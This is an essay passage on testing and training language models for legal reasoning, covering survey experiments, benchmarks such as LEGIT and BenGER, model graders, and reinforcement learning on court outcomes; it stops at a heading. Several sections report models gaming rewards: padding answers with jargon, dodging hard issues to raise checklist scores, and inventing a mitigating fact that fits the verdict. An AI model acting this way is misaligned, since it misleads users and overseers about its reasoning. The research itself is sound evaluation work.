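In 1924 a New York shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a 13-year-old. The boy's mother tried to return it, but the shopkeeper refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found the rifle and took turns shooting with a friend. A stray shot blinded a seven-year-old in one eye. The court held that the sale was the "proximate cause" of the injury, meaning a cause close enough to make the shopkeeper liable.

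Some scholars, known as legal realists, think that judges in such cases first decide who should pay and then call that person's act the cause. Knobe and Shapiro propose instead that people first judge that the sale was wrong, which makes them more inclined to see it as the cause, and only then conclude that the shopkeeper should pay. Knobe and Shapiro argue that legal judgments of proximate cause follow the same criteria as ordinary judgments of causation.

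Part of the evidence comes from a 2008 study by Knobe and Fraser. In their story, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and soon she has none left when she needs one. Assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are not. People were more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem, although both had done the same thing.

Güver and Kneer found that breaking even a silly rule can make someone seem more of a cause of an outcome. For example, a driver might hit a cyclist while breaking a family rule against wearing blue socks. The socks had nothing to do with the crash, so if breaking that rule makes the driver seem more of a cause, the judgment is hard to defend as a sensible part of the concept of causation. Güver and Kneer attribute the effect to a bias that comes from the wish to blame someone.

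### Do models reproduce these patterns?

Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated three published experiments on models, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The eight models, all available in 2025, included GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each decision took place in a new session, so a model could not adjust its answer to fit what it had said about another version of the case. In the main runs, the models played people with assigned ages, incomes and politics. The first two experiments were Jaeger's on negligence, with seven of the models, and Sommers's on the reward points:

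| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in negligence if the skipped precaution was common | 5.0 | 9.7 |
| Rise in negligence if it was worth its cost | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Consent after the lie about the product | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| Consent after the lie about the points | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Most of the models reproduced the direction of each difference. All except Gemini 2.5 Pro gave common practice more weight than cost, and seven of the eight rated consent higher after the lie about the points. Arbel takes this as a sign that the models have learned ordinary thinking as well as legal doctrine, since a model that only repeated the textbooks should have given cost more weight.

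The sizes are much less accurate, and size can decide the label in an answer key. Suppose a tester labels a case "consented" when its average rating is above 4, the middle of the scale. People's average rating for the lie about the points would be above 4, while the models' would be far below it. A model could therefore match the human pattern in Arbel's analysis and still get the label wrong.

The third experiment concerned a $2.99 fee hidden in the fine print after a salesperson had promised no fees. Like the laypeople in the original study, all eight models rated the fee highest on enforceability, lower on consent and lowest on fairness. The lawyers in that study gave the same ranking, so it isn't evidence that the models think like ordinary people. Five of the eight models were closer to the laypeople's ratings than to the lawyers', which is about what chance would produce.

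The original papers came out in 2020 and 2021, so the models' training data may also include descriptions of the results. Using new sessions does not prevent that, and Arbel concedes that some leakage is possible. None of the three experiments was about causation.

### Scoring a question that has no single answer

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) compared 26 models from 2024 and 2025 with 500 Americans on 25 questions, including Tobia's 13. About half of the people gave the reasonable amount, and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times.

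One question was how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take. The median answer was 12 minutes for people and 15 for the models. There is no official correct answer, so the researchers compared the whole spread of answers. Suppose five people answer 5, 10, 12, 15 and 20 minutes, and five models all answer 15. The medians differ by only 3 minutes, but the people's answers range over 15 minutes while the models' answers don't vary at all.

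- **Spread.** The people's median is 12, and their distances from it are 7, 2, 0, 3 and 8. The median distance is 3 minutes. For the models it is 0.
- **Largest gap.** Three of the five people answered 14 minutes or less, and none of the models did. No other cutoff separates the groups by more than these 60 percentage points, so the gap, called D, is 0.60.
- **Direction.** Pair a random model with a random person. The model gives the longer time in 60 percent of pairs and ties in 20 percent. Counting ties as half gives 0.70, where 0.50 would mean that neither group tends to answer higher.

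In the real data, the spreads were also 3 and 0 minutes, D was 0.35 and the direction score was 0.66. The models' typical answer was thus well within the human range, but the models barely disagreed with one another. As with soft labels for divided courts, a tester who scored only the typical answer would miss this lack of disagreement.

The spread of answers differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models usually varied less than people did. Nearly all the models said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice, as if a flexible standard were a fixed rule. As with the mock jurors, part of the difference arises because the same models answered repeatedly. The lack of variety matters more if models stand in for a jury, because 12 copies of a model that give the same answer add little to the opinion of one.

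The models' answers also tended to favor the government and companies. Their median for how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation was 90 days, compared with 10 for people. They gave 12 weeks as an acceptable wait for a criminal trial, where people gave 6, and 5 percent as the share of profits a carmaker should spend on extra safety features, where people gave 15. One exception was the fee cities should charge for a protest permit, which the models set lower than people did.

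Some of these differences may come from knowledge of the law. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and California presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. Since the prompt specified a "legally reasonable" amount, an answer based on these figures would be sensible.

Patel and colleagues also report that the models' answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. They compared sets of 25 answers on a similarity scale where 1 means the same pattern. The models' average similarity was 0.702 to men and 0.695 to women, and 0.706 to people with a bachelor's degree and 0.687 to those without. These gaps are small, and they are statistically significant partly because the test used thousands of simulated pairings drawn from a few hundred people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.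 The human groups differed significantly on only three questions.

### When lay judgment is the right standard

Some legal questions depend on what ordinary people think. In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999), a man tried to claim a fighter jet that a television ad had jokingly offered for Pepsi points. Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the case without a jury because she concluded that no reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel argues that she may have had good reasons for the ruling but had little evidence of how the ad's teenage audience understood it. A survey of those teenagers would be a better label for that question than the judge's guess. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested something similar for statutes when he asked at oral argument whether the most useful approach would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English.

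In other cases, courts deliberately overrule common opinion. In 1932, the owner of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper* argued that going without a reliable radio was reasonable because other tugs did too. Judge Hand rejected this, writing that "courts must in the end say what is required". The UK Supreme Court went further in 2014. The reasonable person is traditionally known in Britain as the man on the Clapham omnibus, and Lord Reed wrote that evidence from actual passengers would be beside the point.

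Tobia replies that custom can matter without being decisive, and that Hand himself thought reasonable care was usually common care. Asking people what is reasonable also differs from counting what they do, because they can condemn a common practice. But Jaeger's results weaken this reply. His respondents were much more lenient when few people took a precaution, so an answer key based on lay judgments might well have favored the tugboat's owner.

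The objection is stronger for consent. If a surgeon lies about the risks of an operation, labeling the patient as having "consented" would reward a model for excusing him, however many people agree with the label. Sommers says that surveys do not settle what the law should be, but she thinks they are useful because jurors bring their own idea of consent to court, and because victims who share that idea may not realize they can complain. Lay judgments are therefore a good key for predicting how jurors will react, but a poor one for advising a patient. For causation, the choice of key depends on whether the influence of broken rules on people's judgments is part of the concept of causation, as Knobe and Shapiro believe, or a bias.

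Surveys also leave out most of what a jury hears. Patel and colleagues' respondents saw no evidence, had no discussion, and finished in under seven minutes on average, or about 16 seconds per question. Their question about traffic stops differs from the one a court would ask. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court tied the lawful length of a stop to the time needed to deal with the traffic violation, so 12 minutes could be too long for a broken taillight but not long enough for a complicated case. Detailed scenarios like Jaeger's fix part of this problem, and researchers could let respondents discuss a case before they answer.

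Another problem is that nearly all of these answers come from Americans recruited online. Tobia et al. (2025) examine whether reasonableness has a common core across legal systems and cultures. Even if it does, and people everywhere place "reasonable" between average and ideal, their numbers could be very different because they would start from different averages. Local answers are an advantage when the law refers to a particular community, provided the survey samples that community.

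For contracts, researchers can use the terms the parties actually agreed to as the key, instead of a court ruling or a poll. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term in real contracts and asked readers to predict what the parties had agreed. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time and language models 88 percent. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual.

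## Does matching the court's outcome show sound reasoning?

Whether the answer key comes from court rulings, surveys or contract terms, the test scores only the model's answer. Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit, and a court orders him to return it because he missed the legal deadline for listing the damage. A model that orders the same thing on the grounds that landlords may never keep deposits gets full credit. Another model applies the correct deadline but rules for the landlord because it accepts his claim that he mailed the list on time. It gets no credit, although its only error was misjudging one piece of evidence.

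When there are only two possible answers, bad reasoning often produces one that matches the court's outcome. Suppose half of 200 answers are soundly reasoned, and those match the court 85 percent of the time. The unsound answers could still match 65 percent of the time if most cases in the test end the same way. Of the 150 matching answers, 85 would be sound, so learning that an answer matched would raise the chance that it was sound from 50 percent to only 57 percent. Of the 50 answers that did not match, 15 would be sound.

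A match is even weaker evidence of sound reasoning when the text hints at the outcome. In the employment tribunal study, a model that saw only 200 suspicious phrases scored higher than PhD students. Watson and colleagues call this a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

### Reasoning and accuracy in Strasbourg cases

In August 2026, Amogh Raina and colleagues measured reasoning and accuracy separately in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* They gave GPT-5.4, released that March, the facts of recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, along with the relevant national law and a list of the precedents the Court had cited. The model had to write an assessment of each case and predict whether the Court had found a violation.

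In such cases, the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the interference had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. One prompt let the model find its own approach, and another set out these four steps in a legal expert's words. The third used a method that GPT-5.4 had worked out from the Court's official guide.

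Three senior law students compared the model's assessments with the Court's and rated how fully each one handled every step, on a scale up to 5. Three newer or rival models did the same:

| Prompt | Students' rating | Model graders' rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method given | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's four steps | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Method taken from the guide | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |
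| Always "violation" | – | – | 77% |

The prompt with the worst-rated reasoning had the highest accuracy, and the prompt with the best-rated reasoning did no better than a program that always answers "violation". But the students rated only 22 different cases, so the lead is one correct prediction, 18 against 17. Across 60 rated responses, ratings averaged 4.27 when the prediction was right and 4.20 when it was wrong, a correlation of 0.08 between rating and correctness.

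These results show that GPT-5.4's accuracy here is no evidence of good reasoning, because always answering "violation" does about as well. They are much weaker evidence that reasoning and accuracy are unrelated in general, because with 60 responses the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3. The ratings also measure how complete an assessment was, and a complete assessment can still be wrong.

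The expert's prompt may also have had an error. As printed in the paper's appendix, its last step tells the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not, which is backwards. If GPT-5.4 received that version, it must have mostly ignored the mistake, since following it would have ruined its accuracy. But even one wrong prediction caused by the mistake would account for the whole difference between the prompts.

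*Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025) shows what the ratings can and cannot detect. A prison had withheld pages that a prisoner's family had printed from the internet for him, which he said were about physiotherapy and a real-estate course. With the expert's prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts strongly suggested the interference was unlawful. The method it had been given required it to predict a violation and stop there, but it went on to the next step. This was a reasoning error, but the Court had accepted that the interference was lawful partly because neither side disputed it, and the model had no access to that fact.

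The students also saw only what GPT-5.4 wrote for them, not the hidden reasoning it produced before each assessment, which averaged roughly 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words). The reasons it gave them may not have been the ones behind its prediction.

### LEGIT

A test can also give credit for the steps in the reasoning. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, did this with 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. Their dataset, LEGIT, leaves out disputes in which the judge has discretion over the result, such as how much to award for pain and suffering.

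A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned each judgment into a description of the facts and a tree of issues. The tree starts with what the claimant wants, then branches into the questions that decide the claim, and then into smaller questions. Each entry records a party's argument and the court's conclusion. The researchers corrected the 300 cases they set aside for testing. The test still has hindsight leakage because the facts come from the whole judgment.

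If the tree has N issues below the top, an answer earns

score = 5 if the outcome is right + 2 × (issues covered / N) + 3 × (issues decided correctly / N)

One of the cases concerns a death. The family sued an insurer whose policy covered accidents that were sudden, fortuitous and external, and the court dismissed the claim. In a simplified version, the tree has four issues: whether the death was an insured accident, and whether it met each of the three conditions. Compare two answers:

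- One dismisses the claim, saying only that the death was not an insured accident. It covers one issue and decides it correctly, so it scores 5 + 0.5 + 0.75 = 6.25.
- The other covers all four issues and gets two of the conditions right. But it wrongly concludes that the man choked, which would be an external cause, and orders the insurer to pay. It scores 0 + 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

OpenAI's o3 made this mistake about choking in the real case, after relying on a paramedic's report. The second answer would be more useful to a lawyer, who could correct one finding and keep the rest. But the formula gives 5 points for the right outcome with no reasoning, and an answer with the wrong outcome can earn at most 5. Lee and colleagues chose these weights because they consider predicting the outcome the main goal.

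Thailand's bar exam instead puts reasoning ahead of the outcome. Its official grading rules, described in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), give a right answer with unusable reasoning at most 1 point out of 10 and a wrong answer with good reasoning 2 to 4 points. That order is better for testing whether a model can reason, and a tester can approximate it with LEGIT by reporting the outcome and issue scores separately.

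To check the scoring, two groups of licensed Korean lawyers graded the same answers to 44 problems. Their agreement was 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This shows that the lawyers could tell whether an answer contained the listed issues, but not that the list was complete.

The best of the 12 models tested, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10. All 12 date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do much better. Some models missed the smaller questions, and others identified them but answered them wrongly. Either failure made a model much more likely to get the larger issue wrong.

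### When reasoning and outcome go together

Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation between an answer's issue scores and whether its outcome was right, which seems to contradict the Strasbourg study. The results probably differ because the Korean outcomes are harder to guess. When a Korean court awards money, a model must name the exact sum and the date from which interest runs. A model that reasons badly will rarely get both right, but it can easily guess "violation" in a Strasbourg case.

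*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) also found that sound reasoning and correct outcomes usually occur together. It tested 12 models on German law exams, in which a student must name the legal rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and then conclude. Models rarely reached a wrong decision after applying the rule well, or a right one after applying it badly. In both studies, though, the same model graded the reasoning and the outcome, and a grader may score the reasoning more generously when it sees a correct outcome.

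BenGER also shows that two models with nearly equal yes-or-no scores can differ greatly when they have to write out a solution. On 531 short legal questions, Llama-4 gave the right yes or no 77 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 79 percent of the time. On 581 full exam cases that required a written solution, Llama-4 passed 4 percent and GPT-5.4 passed 78 percent. The full cases are harder, so some of that gap comes from the task.

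### Who grades the reasoning?

Having lawyers read thousands of answers is expensive, so most of these studies use language models as graders. The graders often agree with each other. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test built on magistrates' work, four model graders ranked the tested models almost identically, with an agreement score of 0.984 out of 1. The paper suggests that the graders were responding to real differences in quality, but they could also agree because they make the same mistakes.

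A Polish experiment gives reason to worry about that. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three models in the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model had to write a ruling. The official examining committee graded the rulings, and so did GPT-4o, which had the grading criteria and the correct legal analysis:

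| Model | Committee, total of 100 | GPT-4o, total of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50. Claude's decision was largely correct, but its reasons contradicted each other and cited articles that do not exist. Grading by outcome alone would probably have given it full credit. GPT-4.1's ruling looked so professional that even the committee at first mistook it for sound work, and GPT-4o apparently made the same mistake without correcting it. The experiment covers a single case and uses a grader from 2024, so it shows how badly a model can grade but not how often models grade that badly.

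Newer graders have done better, at least with human writing. Nagl and colleagues had three people grade each of 45 exam solutions without knowing who wrote them. GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.76. Human scores for the same solution differed by an average of about 24 points out of 100, so the model was well within the range of human disagreement. But the correlation fell to 0.64 on solutions written by models, which are the only kind that tests of AI reasoning contain. All six model graders in the study also did worse on those solutions in a formal test of whether a model can replace a human grader.

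Evidence from other countries is mixed. Yang and colleagues report that four legal experts checked 50 of the Chinese appeal judgments that models wrote for AppellateGen. The experts' scores correlated with the model grader's at 0.71 for logical reasoning and 0.45 for facts. On LEGIT's checklists, agreement between the GPT and Gemini graders and the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74. The graders were more lenient than the lawyers and tended to accept a legal concept that resembled the right one.

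In the Strasbourg study, the three model graders agreed with each other more than the students did (0.41 against 0.09) but correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent but not a valid substitute for people. That may be right, but the students' average is a poor standard for judging the models. Nearly all the students' ratings were 4 or 5, so the small differences between ratings may be mostly noise, which would keep any grader's correlation with the average low.

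The Thai study shows more clearly what agreement among models can hide. Three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers. On ten of them, the examiners agreed with each other as closely as three leading models did. The examiners disagreed on a question about when a director's acts bind a company. In three of the answers, the candidate reached the right result without citing the section that creates the decisive exception. The grading rules do not cover this case. Two examiners gave these answers 6 to 8 points, and the third gave 1 or 2.

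The three examiners disagreed about how much credit a right outcome deserves when the key reason is missing. None of the 26 models consistently graded like the strict examiner, and 22 scored in or near the range of the two more generous ones. A tester who picks the model that best matches the average examiner will never find a strict grader, though a strict grader may be more useful for testing reasoning.

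### Looking for the words behind a prediction

Another approach is to find the passages that led a model to its prediction. Namazov and colleagues trained LegalBERT to recognize violations in cases from their Strasbourg dataset, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the words its predictions depended on. A legal expert read only those words from ten cases and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one.

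MaRC's selections failed on both counts in seven cases and ISR's in nine. Many were scraps such as "agreement . 7 . on". Yet removing the selected words did lower LegalBERT's confidence. On a scale measuring that drop, MaRC's selections scored 0.78 and randomly chosen words scored 0.45. A model can apparently match the Court fairly often by relying on text that a lawyer would find meaningless.

The techniques may be partly to blame, because they can cut a sentence off just before the important word. Today's models can also state their reasons in full sentences, but a lawyer cannot tell from reading them whether those reasons are what led to the prediction.

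### Is the court's opinion a good model answer?

LEGIT and the Strasbourg study both treat the court's written reasons as the standard. But judges write those reasons after reaching a decision, and may omit what influenced it. The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, for example, wrote about the precedent and left out the sympathy that had swayed them. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021), a larger experiment, asked 299 judges from seven countries to set a prison sentence and again found no effect of precedent. However, judges do not always have hidden grounds. Sympathy made no detectable difference in the car accident case.

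Even a judge writing a sincere opinion can start from the conclusion and work backwards to the reasons. *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP* (Santosh, Ashley and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI researcher L. Thorne McCarty, who wrote that in a hard case a lawyer or judge must "construct a theory of the disputed rules that produces the desired legal result". The lawyer or judge must then persuade others that this theory is better than the other side's.

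Opinions also leave out issues the court didn't need to decide. If a court rejects a claim because it was filed too late, a checklist drawn from its opinion gives a model no credit for analyzing the other issues well. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) points out that many decisions come without detailed reasons. A quick conviction like the one in the real Justus case may leave a grader with no reasoning to compare with the model's.

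When judges split, the dissent may be as well argued as the majority opinion. Early researchers in AI and law modeled both sides. In the 1970s, McCarty's TAXMAN program modeled the majority and dissenting arguments in *Eisner v. Macomber* (1920), a Supreme Court case about whether the government could tax a dividend paid in shares. A later system, HYPO, generated arguments about trade secret cases in three steps. It cited the best precedent for one side, responded for the other side by pointing out differences and citing a counterexample, and then gave a rebuttal. Testing whether a model can do this for both sides does not depend on who won, and a model that can do it has shown more skill than one that matches the majority.

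The best defense of judicial opinions is that there is no better public record of what counts as an acceptable legal argument. A judge who decides out of sympathy still has to write reasons that the losing side can attack and a higher court may review. Those reasons can be good even if they played no part in the decision, just as a mathematical proof can be valid even if its author first guessed the theorem. Katz and Zamir write that requiring judges to give written reasons is expected to make them think harder and follow the law more closely, but note that no earlier study had tested whether it stops them from departing from legal rules.

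This defense works well when a model's argument resembles the court's. If an answer raises the same issues and resolves them for similar reasons, it contains reasoning that a court has accepted. The defense works badly when the argument is different, because an opinion records one acceptable line of reasoning and seldom rules out all the others. Model graders make this problem worse. Nagl and colleagues found that theirs disagreed with people especially about solutions that reached the result in a different way from the reference answer. A lawyer should assess any argument that the opinion does not contain before the model loses credit for it.

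## What happens when models are trained with court outcomes as the reward?

A grader that marks down a model's good but unusual argument produces a misleading score. If a developer then trains the model on such scores, the model also learns to stop making the argument.

Developers call this kind of training reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer against a recorded one, and the score is the reward. The method works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers reliably. In law, the recorded answer is often a court's decision.

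### How GRPO works

Most of the published legal experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same case, usually five to eight, and a program scores each one. The algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on the answer's "advantage", which Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, define as

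advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO also limits how much the model can change in one step and penalizes it for becoming too different from the starting model. If all the answers to a case earn the same reward, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from that case.

### What one wrong label does

Suppose a customer slips in a shop and sues. The first court holds the shop liable, and a higher court later reverses, but the dataset contains only the first ruling. The model writes eight answers. Six reject liability and earn 0, and two match the reversed ruling and earn 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are:

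- for the two that match: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for the six that do not: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

Training now favors the reversed ruling, although three quarters of the model's answers agreed with the higher court. If only one answer in eight had matched the reversed ruling, that answer's advantage would have been larger, at +2.65. If none had matched, the wrong label would have done no harm.

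Correcting the label would reverse the sign of every advantage. If a share *e* of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, the average adjustment is therefore

(1 − 2*e*) × the adjustment with correct labels

With 5 percent label noise, training still pushes the model in the right direction at 90 percent of full strength. Errors concentrated in one kind of case are much worse. If a court wrongly rejects 80 percent of a certain type of asylum claim, the strength for those claims is −60 percent, meaning that training teaches the model to reject them. These figures come only from arithmetic, and none of the experiments below compares a model trained on reversed rulings with one trained on corrected labels.

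### The reward in JPO

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, describe one of the most detailed rewards of this kind, published in August 2026 for Chinese criminal cases. Their training has two stages. First, a large model that has seen both the facts and the judgment writes an explanation in four steps, covering the facts, the statutes, the charge and the sentence. A smaller model learns to imitate about 240,000 of these explanations. It then trains on about 9,700 further cases with an algorithm closely related to GRPO and this reward:

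reward = 0.75 × legal accuracy + 0.0625 × structure + 0.1875 × consistency

Legal accuracy combines four terms:

- **Format** checks that the answer follows the required layout.
- **Statute** multiplies precision by recall. If the court applied two articles and the model names both plus a wrong third one, it earns 2/3 × 2/2 = 0.67. If it names only one of the two, it earns 1/1 × 1/2 = 0.50, so adding a wrong article costs less than leaving out a right one.
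- **Charge** uses the same formula.
- **Sentence** gives partial credit for coming close: exp(−3 × |predicted − actual| / actual). Predicting 10 months when the court imposed 12 earns 0.61, and predicting 8 when it imposed 5 earns 0.17.

The structure term rewards the model for including all four steps and writing enough in each. The consistency term uses statistics from past cases to check that the statutes fit the facts, the charge fits the statutes, and the sentence fits the charge.

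The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, on cases from 2024 to 2026. The sentence score uses the same formula as the reward.

| Training | Statutes (F1) | Charge (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.114 |
| Imitation only | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 |
| Imitation, then a reward for outcomes only | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 |
| Imitation, then full JPO | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 |

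Imitation accounts for most of the improvement on statutes and charges, while the rewards matter most for sentencing. Full JPO also gives some words more weight than others during training. This weighting alone raised the sentencing score from 0.501 to 0.536, so not all of the improvement in the last step comes from the reward.

Removing the consistency term from full JPO lowered the sentence score to 0.481, and removing the structure term lowered it to 0.512. Weighting the three parts of the reward equally lowered it to 0.494, so the model did best when legal accuracy had the most weight.

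The trained model slightly outscored DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.512) and GPT-5.2 (0.489), which are far larger but had no training on this task. Newer models may do better. JPO does worse on kinds of cases it wasn't trained on. A 7-billion-parameter version scored 0.551 on sentencing in ordinary cases but 0.351 in cases with several defendants.

### Rewarding the reasoning too

A reward for outcomes gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound argument, so several projects add a reward for the reasoning.

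**Unilaw-R1** (October 2025) adds another model's assessment of the reasoning's legal validity to the reward. Its labels are answers to Chinese bar exam questions rather than court rulings, so they aren't affected by reversals or differences between judges. A right answer in the right format gets 1.0 even if the grading model gives the reasoning no credit, while a wrong answer gets at most 0.3.

Cai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, which averaged 46.6 percent on three legal tests. Imitation raised the average to 48.0 percent, and GRPO raised it to 50.4. The final score of 53.2 percent also depends on models criticizing and revising the answers before submitting them. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 57.6 without this training. A graph in the paper shows that the model learned faster and was more accurate with the validity reward than without it.

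**LegalΔ** (August 2025) rewards reasoning that makes the model more confident in its answer. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalΔ*, trained models on about 7,000 items, a mix of Chinese criminal cases and exam questions. They multiply the reward for a correct answer by

σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

ΔQ is the model's internal score for the answer after the reasoning, minus its score without the reasoning. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor is 0.5 when the reasoning doesn't change the score, and 0.88 when ΔQ is 10.

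The 14-billion-parameter version predicted 67.1 percent of sentences correctly, compared with 56.2 percent after GRPO training without this factor and 42.6 percent before any training. F1 for charges rose only from 61.7 to 62.8, and accuracy at calculating sums of money fell from 79.8 to 79.4 percent. Confidence is also a poor measure of an argument's soundness, because a bad argument can make a model more confident too.

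**LEGIT**, the Korean benchmark with a checklist of issues for each case, can also supply rewards. Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model from 2025, with GRPO, sampling eight answers per case. Rewarding the model for its full checklist score raised that score from 4.02 to 4.77 out of 10, while rewarding it only for the right outcome raised the score to 4.31. The model trained on the checklist also got more outcomes right than the one trained on outcomes alone.

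However, the model trained on the checklist covered fewer issues than it did before training. Lee and colleagues think this is because a mistake on a small issue tends to undermine the larger conclusion, so the model does better by addressing only straightforward issues. In the insurance case about a sudden death, such a model might conclude that the death was sudden without addressing its cause. Giving the original model relevant statutes and precedents, with no extra training, raised its score by about 0.4 and improved its coverage.

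The researchers ran each version of the training only once, so some of the difference between 4.77 and 4.31 may be luck. Because LEGIT contains no discretionary disputes, the experiment also can't show whether the same rewards would help when the law allows several answers.

*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models that search legal databases. Suppose a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Whether this is theft or fraud depends on what the owner intended when handing it over. A model that searches only for "elements of the crime of fraud" may miss this, and a reward for the outcome cannot show which search went wrong. The researchers had a model compare successful and failed attempts at the same case and write criteria for good searches. Updating these criteria during training worked better than keeping them fixed. But an attempt counts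 as successful if it matches the court's decision, so a wrong label could also produce bad criteria.

All of these rewards depend at least partly on a correct answer. *Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) dropped that part and rewarded Qwen3-8B only for citations, legal jargon and length. The model's accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50 to 7 percent, mainly because it stopped giving usable answers. Its responses grew until they hit the length limit, often before they reached the answer. It answered only about 35 questions and got 66 percent of those right. Rewarding it for matching court rulings, even unreliable ones, would have given it a reason to answer.

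### The commonest outcome

Direct evidence shows that these rewards can teach a model to favor one answer without teaching it when that answer applies. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors on whether to charge a suspect. Unlike court datasets, the collection includes suspects whom prosecutors released because the evidence was weak, there was no crime, or the offense did not deserve punishment.

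The researchers trained models with a simple reward for the right decision, increasing the share of each type of decision in the training data in turn. Sometimes the model became more inclined to give whichever answer had become more common. Other times the reward provided too little information to teach a difficult legal distinction. Either way, the model did not gain a general ability to tell the cases apart.

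Lu and colleagues also compared LegalΔ with the model it was trained from. With training, F1 for recognizing weak evidence fell from 0.47 to 0.40, but F1 for cases with no crime or no legal liability rose from 0.26 to 0.41. Training that included court convictions had mixed effects and did not simply bias the model toward finding guilt.

The choice of training cases can also mean that some answers are never rewarded. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on Chinese cases. Its developers had removed death sentences, life sentences and cases with no prison term, so the model was never rewarded for predicting that a defendant would stay out of prison.

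### A court's habits

The concern that rewards teach a model the court's habits is supported more by argument than by measurement. A right-or-wrong reward, like hard labels, pushes a model toward certainty. If seven in ten judges would convict Henry Justus, the model gets the most reward by always answering "guilty".

JPO's consistency term also pushes the model toward the usual sentence for a charge by rewarding that sentence most. Suppose sentences for some crime average 12 months, with a standard deviation of 6. A prediction of 24 months scores only 0.14 on this part of the reward, even if the court imposed 24 months. When Kang and colleagues removed this part, the sentence score fell from 0.536 to 0.497. Leaning toward the usual sentence apparently helps a model match the courts, but if the courts are routinely too harsh, it will make the model too harsh as well.

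None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different courts' rulings and compared the results. That experiment would show how much a model adopts the tendencies of the court whose rulings it is trained on.

### Reasons fitted to the verdict

The model that wrote JPO's training explanations had already seen each judgment. In early experiments, Kang and colleagues found that it worked backward from the verdict, so they instructed it to reason forward from the facts.

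The researchers then tested whether the trained model's answers depended on the facts. Legal experts changed one decisive detail in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The 7-billion-parameter JPO model changed its answer in the legally expected direction 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent after imitation alone and 43 percent before any training. A version trained on explanations that started from the verdict did so only 60 percent of the time.

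This is good evidence that the quality of the explanations matters and that JPO improves on imitation. It doesn't show what a reward for outcomes alone would do, because the comparison didn't include one.

A sample answer in the paper shows how an outcome reward can fail to penalize an invented reason. A man pushed his neighbor during an argument about drainage pipes and broke the neighbor's leg. The answer starts from a sentence of about one year, which is what the court imposed. It then takes off two months because the man surrendered and confessed, though neither appears in the case facts printed in the paper. The answer earned full marks for the statute and the charge, and 0.61 for the sentence. If the court had imposed 10 months, it would have earned full marks for the sentence too.

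### Rewards from formally encoded law

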